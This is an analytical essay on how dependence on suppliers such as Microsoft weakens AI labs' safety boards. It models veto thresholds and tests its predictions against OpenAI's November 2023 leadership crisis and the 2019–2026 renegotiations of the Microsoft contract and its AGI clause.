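A threat is believable only if carrying it out would cost the supplier less than giving way. Suppose a delayed launch would cost a cloud company 15, while withdrawing its capacity would cost it 25 because data centers would sit idle and its stake in the lab would lose value. The company would do better to accept the delay, and a board that knows this can treat *p* as close to zero. In a chip shortage, however, the company could quickly rent the capacity to someone else, so withdrawing might cost it only 8, which would make the threat believable. The shortage also makes the capacity harder for the lab to replace, so it raises both *p* and *L*.

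Giving way could hurt a supplier more than one late launch would, if this lab and others then expected further concessions. The supplier might therefore carry out a threat at a loss so that labs take its next one seriously. But its other cloud customers may not want to rely on a company that cuts people off. *Hold Back or Held Back?* (Crook, Craighead and Autry, 2017) observes that researchers understand less about when stronger firms should not or cannot use their power than about how they use it.

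Mild retaliation is usually a more credible threat than a complete break because the supplier loses less from it. A lab can make either threat less credible through its contract, for example by requiring the supplier to pay heavy damages if it withdraws or slows deliveries because of a safety delay. Such a clause could help a board more than an additional legal power that the board is afraid to use.

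### Other reasons a board might lose its power

Founders, competitors and staff who hold shares can weaken a board even when no supplier is involved. Founders often want growth as well as safety, and they influence what the directors hear about a model, which can lower the directors' estimate of *B*.

Staff who own shares lose money if the board delays a profitable product, and they can pressure the board by threatening to leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders while giving a strong profit motive to people and companies they couldn't do without. The chapter builds on work by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure.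 It describes its explanation of what happened at OpenAI as speculative.

Competition makes a veto less useful. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each lab can slow its own work but not its rivals'. If a rival will soon release something just as dangerous, delaying a model avoids less harm, so *B* is smaller.

### Seven predictions

For each prediction below, we give a result that would count against it and state what at least one of these other causes would lead us to expect.

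1. A board's powers last longest on matters the supplier doesn't care about. On those matters *p* is zero, however dependent the lab is. A board might lose control of launch dates while still deciding which safety research to publish. It would count against the prediction if boards gave way just as often on decisions that made no difference to the supplier. If the founder is the real cause, the board should give way on whatever the founder wants, so the best tests are decisions on which the founder and the supplier disagree. An analyst should also compare decisions that were equally important to the board. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss may let minor matters go by choice, to build a reputation for intervening only when it is justified.

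2. Legal powers weaken most when one firm supplies compute, capital and distribution together. Suppose that losing these would cost a lab 40, 20 and 15. If three firms supply them, a quarrel with the compute supplier costs 40, and a board with *B* = 30 acts as long as *p* is below 0.75. If one firm supplies all three, the same quarrel costs 75 and the limit falls to 0.4. That firm would also lose more from a break, which should lower *p*, so the real effect may be smaller. The prediction fails if boards with three separate suppliers give way as often as boards with one. Staff with shares would press for profit equally hard in both cases.

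3. Legal powers are weakest at funding rounds, at contract renewals and in the middle of training runs. At those times the lab needs money or capacity soon and can't easily replace a supplier. The board also has less time to investigate. Concessions spread evenly over the year would count against the prediction, and so would concessions that mostly came just after the lab had raised money and signed long contracts. Staff hoping to sell shares would also press hardest around a funding round, so renewals and training runs are better tests. If competition is the cause, concessions should cluster around rivals' launches.

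4. A board regains its powers, and the lab gets better terms, once the lab has alternatives. Alternatives reduce *L*. Biotech firms' tendency to renegotiate their alliances when money became easier to raise supports this, at least for the terms. The CMA likewise cited OpenAI's new sources of compute and money as reasons why it relied less on Microsoft. The prediction fails if a lab gets real alternatives and neither its terms nor its board's freedom improves. If only the terms improve, the company has gained but its board hasn't, which is what we would expect if the founder were the one holding the board back. Recovery could also be slow, because a second supplier doesn't bring back directors who left while the lab was dependent.

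5. High mutual dependence brings fewer threats but more pressure to merge. The supplier would suffer too much from a break for its threats to be believable, while a merger would remove the danger for both sides. This follows Piskorski and Casciaro's finding that mutual dependence encouraged mergers and power imbalance discouraged them. A merger is worse for a safety board than a threat because it can abolish the board's powers altogether. Two results would count against the prediction: frequent threats from suppliers that a break would badly hurt, or mergers mostly with labs that the buyer could easily have done without. Competition would lead a cloud company that had fallen behind in AI to buy a good lab whether or not the two already depended on each other.

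6. A board yields to pressure for revenue when fixed commitments replace a single supplier. Suppose a lab uses several suppliers, so that *L* is 40 and *p* only 0.1. The expected cost of retaliation is 4. But the lab has promised to pay all of them whether or not it uses the capacity. If delaying a model adds 20 percentage points to the chance of missing those payments, and missing them would cost 150, the delay costs another 30. The total of 34 is more than the 30 that the veto is worth, so the board lets the launch go ahead although nobody has threatened it. The prediction fails if labs with heavy commitments delay profitable models as often as similar labs without them. Competition would hurry both kinds of lab.

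7. Legal powers can fade without visible conflict. Directors who expect retaliation don't provoke it, and after a while managers stop bringing them proposals that the supplier would dislike. Silence alone can't confirm this, so an analyst needs records of decisions that the board considered and dropped. It would count against the prediction if directors regularly discussed the supplier's likely reaction and went ahead anyway, or if they dropped proposals for unrelated reasons. If the founder is the cause, the records should show that the directors never received the information they needed.

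An unused veto is also hard to interpret because managers may be so sure the board would block a reckless launch that they never propose one, in which case the veto is working. Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring authority by how often a boss overrules subordinates requires correcting for this self-censorship. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the stricter view that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They would also count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more useful here because a board with real authority should often get its way before a vote.

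### Where the two theories disagree

The next table shows how far each theory supports the predictions. Aghion and Tirole's work adds to the third and seventh predictions, and Aghion and Bolton's work adds to the third, fourth and sixth.

| Prediction | Resource dependence | Hold-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Powers last where the supplier is indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| 2. One firm supplying everything is worst | Yes | Only if the lab has adapted to that firm |
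| 3. Timing matters | Partly, since shortages matter more | Yes |
| 4. Alternatives restore powers and terms | Yes, mainly powers | Yes, mainly terms |
| 5. Mutual dependence leads to mergers | Yes | No, since one-sided exposure is enough |
| 6. Fixed commitments create pressure for revenue | Partly, since the lab now depends on its customers | Partly, since the commitments tie the lab down |
| 7. Powers fade quietly | Yes | No, since the supplier should ask for something |

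Mergers are the clearest way to test the theories against each other. If a lab has spent years adapting its systems to those of a cloud company that hardly needs it, Williamson's reasoning supports a merger, while Piskorski and Casciaro's finding suggests the cloud company would refuse.

A glut of chips would be another test. If boards became bolder as soon as capacity was easy to find, that would point to resource dependence, whereas continued caution at the next renewal among labs tied to one supplier would point to hold-up.

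## First test: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Those five days are unusually well documented. The CMA read both companies' internal documents, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, produced text messages, depositions and sworn testimony. However, GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the lawsuit's documents, describes them as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims.

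### What the board and Microsoft each held

The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Because the nonprofit controlled the entity that managed the business, its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

Microsoft had no vote on that decision, but it did have approval rights over some others. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed these as changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over these matters. By 2023, according to the CMA, its votes generally covered only the protections that financial investors typically get.

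Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud provider, and it had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions including artificial general intelligence. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI.

It is less clear whether Microsoft still owed OpenAI money that it could have withheld to apply pressure. A January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, states that Microsoft "agreed" in January 2023 to invest $10 billion, but does not state how much it had paid by November. The CMA describes the $10 billion as invested in January 2023.

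### The five days

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday night that she would take over from Altman. On Friday they voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Murati warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Brockman had quit by that night, as had the head of research and a handful of other researchers. Nadella said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and to Murati.

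On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to form a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching its pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

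The board still didn't want Altman back. On Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. In the same statement he said he looked forward to working with Shear.

On Monday OpenAI's employees wrote to the board that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman unless all the directors left, and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone (6abc, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit in protest*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed the letter (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever had changed sides and was calling for the whole board, including himself, to leave. Investors were also pressing the directors to resign. Nadella told interviewers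 that OpenAI's governance had to change because "surprises are bad" (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, 2023).

Microsoft confirmed publicly on Tuesday morning that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Late that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on it. The departing directors got two concessions in return. Altman faced an internal investigation into his conduct (Meyer 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*), and he stayed off the board until March 2024.

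### Microsoft's say in choosing the new directors

During Tuesday's negotiations, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors, whose names GeekWire reported when the trial made them public. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the following March.

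Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored his views and that Altman had started these discussions. The CMA concluded that Altman had consulted Microsoft but that its role was not decisive. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said a profit-seeking corporation was "essentially choosing the board members" of a charity.

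The texts support something between these two accounts. Microsoft seems to have been better at blocking candidates for the board than at getting its own appointed. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure OpenAI didn't "blow up". For a board meant to put safety first, these criteria may have mattered more than Altman's return, because the new directors would decide whether to use the board's powers next time.

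### What the trial did and did not decide

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain and that Microsoft had helped them. He also alleged that Microsoft had made OpenAI "inextricably dependent" on its cloud, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. This part of his case resembled resource dependence theory.

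Musk's lawyers also cited Nadella's remark to the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", which they took as a description of control. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's explanation that he had been talking about technology at a time when customers needed reassurance. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had its own position in AI.

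Nadella's version is plausible, since Microsoft had sold products built on OpenAI's models to customers who were watching OpenAI fall apart. But it doesn't make the remark harmless, because a supplier that can carry on without a lab can threaten it more believably. Nadella also testified that Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, and he had worried in 2022 about Microsoft becoming the next IBM. The remark and the testimony can both be true, because Microsoft's license covered the models OpenAI had already built, but to get better ones it needed the people who could build them.

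The jury did not rule on any of this because, on May 18, 2026, its nine members found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but the judge accepted their finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The finding also ended the claims against Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). The verdict form shows answers only to questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

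The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against Microsoft's influence in November 2023. A verdict on the merits wouldn't have settled the matter either, because Musk's claims concerned what OpenAI did with his donations. The testimony is more useful because the witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it.

### Why almost all the staff threatened to leave

Money is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. This gave employees a strong reason to want him back at OpenAI, but much less reason to follow him to Microsoft, which would also have ended the sale. Microsoft's $25 billion could have made up for the loss, but the letter mentions only jobs, and it isn't clear that the staff knew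 about the money. Their threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, since most of them stood to gain from Altman's return to OpenAI.

The board's silence about its reasons probably did as much damage. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the other directors' request, he had written a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra. The staff saw none of this at the time, so they had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew without being able to check the accusation against him. Their letter complained that the board had not explained itself, and Nadella testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from the directors either.

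Loyalty to Altman and Brockman was another motive. The researchers who quit on Friday left two days before Microsoft announced any offer and while a share sale was pending, so money does not explain their decision well. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told the two men they would resign. Noam Brown, a research scientist, said that without them there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

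These motives are hard to separate because each was a reason to sign. Some employees may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. None of the three motives depends on Microsoft, so OpenAI's board could have faced a revolt even if it had rented its computing power from ten small companies and owed them nothing.

The board had also been weak before the crisis because it was poorly informed, a problem unrelated to suppliers. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch, a year before the crisis. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. This is the information problem that Aghion and Tirole describe. It may help explain why the directors acted so secretly in 2023, and therefore why the staff knew so little about their reasons.

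### Whether the threat would have worked without Microsoft's offer

Toner gave the most direct evidence. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In her view, it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat and gave Altman much more leverage. She had a reason to say so, because blaming Microsoft takes some of the blame off the board. But her account still matters because she was one of the directors, and the question is what they believed at the time.

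Sutskever instead said he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary". His explanation is consistent with Toner's account, but it could be true even if Microsoft had made no offer. According to the staff letter, the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The threat would have had little force if all the directors had really believed this, but Sutskever, at least, did not.

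The order of events gives Toner some support. The directors knew on Friday that people were leaving, and on Sunday they chose Shear anyway. They gave way only after Microsoft's offer and the letter. But these came within a day of each other, and the letter relied on the offer, so the sequence can't show how much each contributed.

The threshold rule for a board's veto helps here if we replace the threat of losing a supplier with the threat of losing the staff. In the table, *B* is the harm the board avoids by keeping Altman out. The numbers are invented.

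| | Before the offer | After the offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoided, *B* | 30 | 15 |
| Chance that most of the staff leave | 20% | 60% |
| Loss if they leave | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 60 |
| What the board does | Stands firm | Gives way |

The offer hurts the board by making a mass departure more likely, since employees have somewhere to go together. It also makes the dismissal less useful for safety, because Altman could build the same kind of models at Microsoft, with much of the same team and no nonprofit board above him. Toner's phrase about the best way to pursue the mission suggests that the directors had something like this in mind.

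The table also shows that the directors would have given way without the offer if they had already put the chance of a mass departure above 30%. They might well have put it that high, because other companies also wanted these researchers. Nadella testified that he feared they would start their own company or go to Google or Musk's xAI, and said that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band". But finding work at several companies is slower than moving together to one, and some employees might have stayed at OpenAI once they saw their colleagues leaving for different companies.

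The CMA's judgment seems about right. It called Microsoft "an influential actor" in these events but not their driver, and found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. It also found that Altman, his executives and the staff had each played an important part. Unlike Musk's lawyers, the CMA had no claim to prove, but its published decision leaves out passages the companies considered confidential.

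### Three of the predictions

The first prediction is that a board keeps its powers longest on matters its supplier doesn't care about. Microsoft cared a great deal about who ran OpenAI, and the board's choice lasted less than five days. This fits the prediction, but Altman and the staff wanted the same outcome as Microsoft, so it is impossible to tell a supplier's influence from a founder's in this case. The appointment of Summers is the one clear point on which Microsoft had doubts but Altman was willing to accept the directors' terms. Smith worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, so the old directors got their way on a matter Microsoft clearly cared about, which counts slightly against the prediction.

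The second prediction is that a board is weakest when one firm supplies compute, capital and distribution together. Microsoft came close to supplying all three in 2023, yet the directors dismissed Altman and barely warned Microsoft. Dependence on a single supplier didn't stop this board from using its power, though it may have stopped the decision from lasting. No similar lab with three separate suppliers had dismissed its chief executive, so there is no case to compare this one with.

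The evidence for the third prediction, about timing, is mixed. The pending share sale made November a bad month to provoke the staff. But the main agreement with Microsoft was less than a year old and ran until 2030, so no renewal was near. The timing put pressure on the board mainly through employees who wanted to sell shares, as the rival explanation would predict.

Even the points that fit are weak support, because these predictions came after the crisis and partly drew on it.

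### How much dependence explains

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft explains why the staff's threat to leave was believable much better than it explains why they made it. The CMA's published account of the reversal mentions no threat by Microsoft to cut off computing power or money. Nadella publicly promised the opposite, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors. But Microsoft gave the staff somewhere to go. Its computing power and its license probably made the move more attractive, because researchers could expect to continue similar work, which few other employers could offer. The resources that OpenAI depended on therefore helped indirectly to defeat its board.

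Hold-up explains less of what happened, because Microsoft didn't use the crisis to demand a lower price or a better contract, although it did get a say over directors and, in December, an observer at board meetings. A simpler explanation for the job offers is that Microsoft itself stood to lose if OpenAI's staff left. Nadella testified that a mass departure would be "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft", and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Hiring them would have amounted to a merger without the shareholders' consent, and research on mutual dependence would lead us to expect roughly that from a partner in Microsoft's position.

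The board needed OpenAI's employees more than any other resource, and it had done little to keep their support. Microsoft's offer to hire them was probably the second most important cause of the reversal, after the employees' revolt. An analyst measuring a lab's dependence should therefore count its staff alongside compute, capital and distribution, and ask whether any one supplier could hire most of the staff over a weekend.

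## Second test: OpenAI renegotiates with Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft have been renegotiating their contract for seven years. In that time OpenAI went from one cloud supplier to several, so the contract is a good test of whether having other suppliers gets a lab better terms and gives its board more freedom. The companies have published summaries of most versions but not the full contracts, so some of the terms below come from court testimony or press reports.

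### 2019: exclusivity in return for money and compute

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion (OpenAI 2019). OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power. It decided to license some of its technology rather than build a product, which was the obvious way to raise the money but "would mean changing our focus". Microsoft became its only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology.

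Microsoft wanted Azure to be able to run very large AI systems, and OpenAI was a demanding customer to build for. Microsoft's main concession, which probably seemed minor, was to accept a license that covered only "pre-AGI technologies". It would have no claim on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This limit became known as the AGI clause.

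### 2021 and 2023: an investment Microsoft couldn't undo

According to Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, Microsoft reportedly invested another $2 billion between 2019 and 2023, although neither company confirmed the figure. In January 2023, Microsoft promised up to $10 billion more.

These deals also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door" in testimony that GeekWire reported. Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. In an internal email from April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment, Nadella worried that his company would end up like IBM, with OpenAI in the position Microsoft had once held. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft then sold much the same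 software to IBM's competitors.

The license protected Nadella by giving Microsoft time to build up its own knowledge if OpenAI became difficult. The possible reward was also large. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

By June 30, 2026, Microsoft had paid only $11.9 billion of that money, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a Chinese business report on Microsoft's annual filing. So it must have had at least $1.1 billion left to withhold when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023.

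### January 2025: a right of first refusal

By 2024 OpenAI seems to have wanted more compute than Microsoft was supplying. That June, Microsoft allowed an exception to its exclusivity, and OpenAI began using Azure's software on Oracle's machines. Groza notes that commentators attributed the deal to a compute shortage and thought investors had to push Microsoft into accepting it.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data center project with Oracle and others. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's ability to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI still needed permission.

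Microsoft gave way on capacity that it couldn't or didn't want to supply. It kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and Azure's position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. All of these were to last until 2030. OpenAI also committed to large new purchases of Azure services.

OpenAI quickly used its new freedom. In March it announced a CoreWeave deal that Groza puts at $12 billion, and that summer it arranged to run services on Google's cloud.

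### October 2025: Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization

OpenAI then wanted to turn its business, in which investors could earn only limited returns, into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. Microsoft could veto the change. In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to rumors, OpenAI was considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behavior.

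OpenAI was also short of time. It stood to lose as much as $10 billion if the conversion didn't happen by New Year's Eve, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. On October 28, about nine weeks before the deadline, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement.

| | Before | From October 28, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's financial claim | Limited returns | About 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, with no limit on returns |
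| New compute | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | To 2030, excluding AGI | To 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with other companies |
| OpenAI's products other than its API | Tied more closely to Azure | Allowed on any cloud |

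Microsoft's new stake was already worth more on paper than the $92 billion the company had projected in its 2023 memo. OpenAI got its conversion and the freedom to choose its compute suppliers. It could also release some models for anyone to download, and it kept its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's license.

### February 2026: Amazon and the meaning of "stateless"

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, adds that Amazon's cloud became the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

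But the API was still exclusive to Azure. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said the exclusivity covered "stateless" APIs. A stateless system keeps no memory between requests, so the customer must send everything the model needs each time. An agent that works on one task for days needs memory that lasts between requests. A trade article reposted on longform.social argues that the wording let OpenAI create a new kind of product on Amazon's cloud, outside Microsoft's reach.

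The companies said their agreements had "always contemplated" deals like this one. Microsoft had suggested it might dispute the deal, Foley reports, but didn't go to court. Azure would still host Frontier and any stateless requests that came through Amazon, and Microsoft would share in the revenue.

### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Two months later Microsoft gave up the rest of its exclusivity. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that lets it sell all its products on any cloud and makes Microsoft's license, which runs to 2032, non-exclusive. Products will still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own until 2030, up to a total cap.

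The Information put that maximum at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* had put the revenue share at roughly 20%. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning about $190 billion in revenue subject to the share. In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), PitchBook expects this to happen around 2028 and calculates that without the cap, OpenAI couldn't cover its costs before its infrastructure bills peak.

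OpenAI gave up the chance that a finding of AGI would end the payments early, and Microsoft gave up the chance of much larger payments. OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell the same technology to Microsoft's competitors, as Microsoft had done with IBM's. But Microsoft was better prepared than IBM had been. It had invested in Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, and in June it released seven AI models of its own, which Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described as a way to rely less on OpenAI.

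Malik's (2026) article of July 28, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, appears to be a late description of the April amendment. Malik wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the terms match those of April, and 陆's account from August also gives April as the latest revision.

### Who could declare AGI, and what would have followed

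The AGI clause originally gave power to the nonprofit's board. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website in 2023: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Microsoft would have no right to anything OpenAI built that the board considered AGI, and the board could keep it off the market.

| Period | Who decided | Effect of a finding of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
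| 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's license would not cover the AGI system |
| 2023 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, reportedly using a profit test | The same |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Microsoft would lose its revenue share, its exclusivity and its rights to research methods, but keep its license to models until 2032 |
| Since April 27, 2026 | Not publicly known | None on the revenue share or on the license to models |

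Accounts of the early clause differ on how much of Microsoft's licenses would have ended. OpenAI's wording excluded the AGI system itself, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes Microsoft's existing licenses as ending once the board declared AGI. Either outcome would have hurt Microsoft badly, because its customers would have wanted the new system.

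From 2023 the board's power was probably much weaker than the website suggested. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is an odd test for a safeguard, because a system could be extremely dangerous without being that profitable, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it.

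The profit target OpenAI had to meet to escape may also have been set to rise each year. GeekWire reports that a footnote in Microsoft's 2023 memo showed the limit on its return rising 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If the profit test used the same limits, a $100 billion target would have grown to about $207 billion after four increases (100 × 1.2⁴).

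Even without the profit test, Microsoft could have challenged almost any declaration of AGI in court, because the charter's definition is so vague. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of how anyone could measure whether a system outperforms most humans at valuable work before people have used it widely. The Decoder noted that Altman himself called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025.

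A board deciding whether to declare AGI would also have had to consider retaliation by Microsoft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declaration would free OpenAI from obligations worth 40 if it survived a legal challenge, and that Microsoft would retaliate at a cost to OpenAI of 30 whether or not the declaration survived. The board should then declare AGI only if the chance of winning in court is above 30/40, or 75%. If OpenAI had several other suppliers, the retaliation might cost it only 10, and the threshold would fall to 25%. New suppliers were therefore making OpenAI's sole right to declare AGI easier to use when OpenAI gave up that right in October 2025.

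After the October agreement, Transformer pointed out that nobody had explained how the expert panel would work or which definition it would apply. OpenAI still had to make the first declaration before the panel could act. The February joint statement left the definition and the process unchanged.

In April the companies made the revenue share payable "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. They are very likely right about payments, but the announcement didn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the clause may still have some smaller effect.

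### Whether the nonprofit lost a safeguard or sold it

Critics of the recapitalization count the AGI clause among the nonprofit's losses. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, says that OpenAI once "explicitly reserved" AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit now has no special right over AGI.

It may never have been able to use the one it had. OpenAI was losing money, so it was far from meeting the profit test, and until 2025 it depended on Microsoft for most of its compute. The nonprofit was also poorly equipped to judge a disputed case. Nadella testified that he didn't know of any full-time employees there before March 2026, though he may not have been well placed to know.

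However, Microsoft reportedly held up the whole conversion to get rid of the clause, which it probably would not have done if the clause were worthless. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early. Windows Central repeated claims that OpenAI had considered doing this when it released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. If so, OpenAI's managers still saw a use for the clause as a way out of a commercial contract, though this was far from its original purpose.

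The nonprofit got a larger stake in the business in return. It had held about 2%, plus a right to all profits above the investors' limits, and it ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The larger stake and the warrant were compensation for everything the nonprofit gave up, including the extra profits, so there is no way to tell how much was for the AGI clause.

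The price may also have been too low. The blogger thezvi estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the exchange was fair. All three writers oppose the deal, and their estimates depend on how profitable OpenAI becomes.

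"Sold" is still the most accurate word, since the nonprofit's directors unanimously approved the exchange and the nonprofit was paid. But Microsoft's contribution to the exchange was its consent to the conversion, which OpenAI's for-profit company and its investors needed more than the nonprofit did.

### Hold-up by Microsoft, and by OpenAI

Microsoft's behavior in 2025 looks a lot like hold-up. OpenAI had funding that depended on the conversion, a deadline was approaching, and Microsoft reportedly demanded a change to another part of the contract before it would agree. That part was a governance term, so this is also the best example in the record of a supplier using its leverage to weaken a board's powers.

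The deal doesn't fit the hold-up model perfectly. Hold-up usually exploits a gap in a contract, but there was no gap here because Microsoft had negotiated its veto in 2019. The conversion would also change the value of Microsoft's investment, which gave it a legitimate reason to bargain. OpenAI also got rid of the right of first refusal in the same deal. The $250 billion Azure commitment doesn't measure what Microsoft extracted, since OpenAI receives compute for the money. Only the amount above what other suppliers would have charged could count as extraction.

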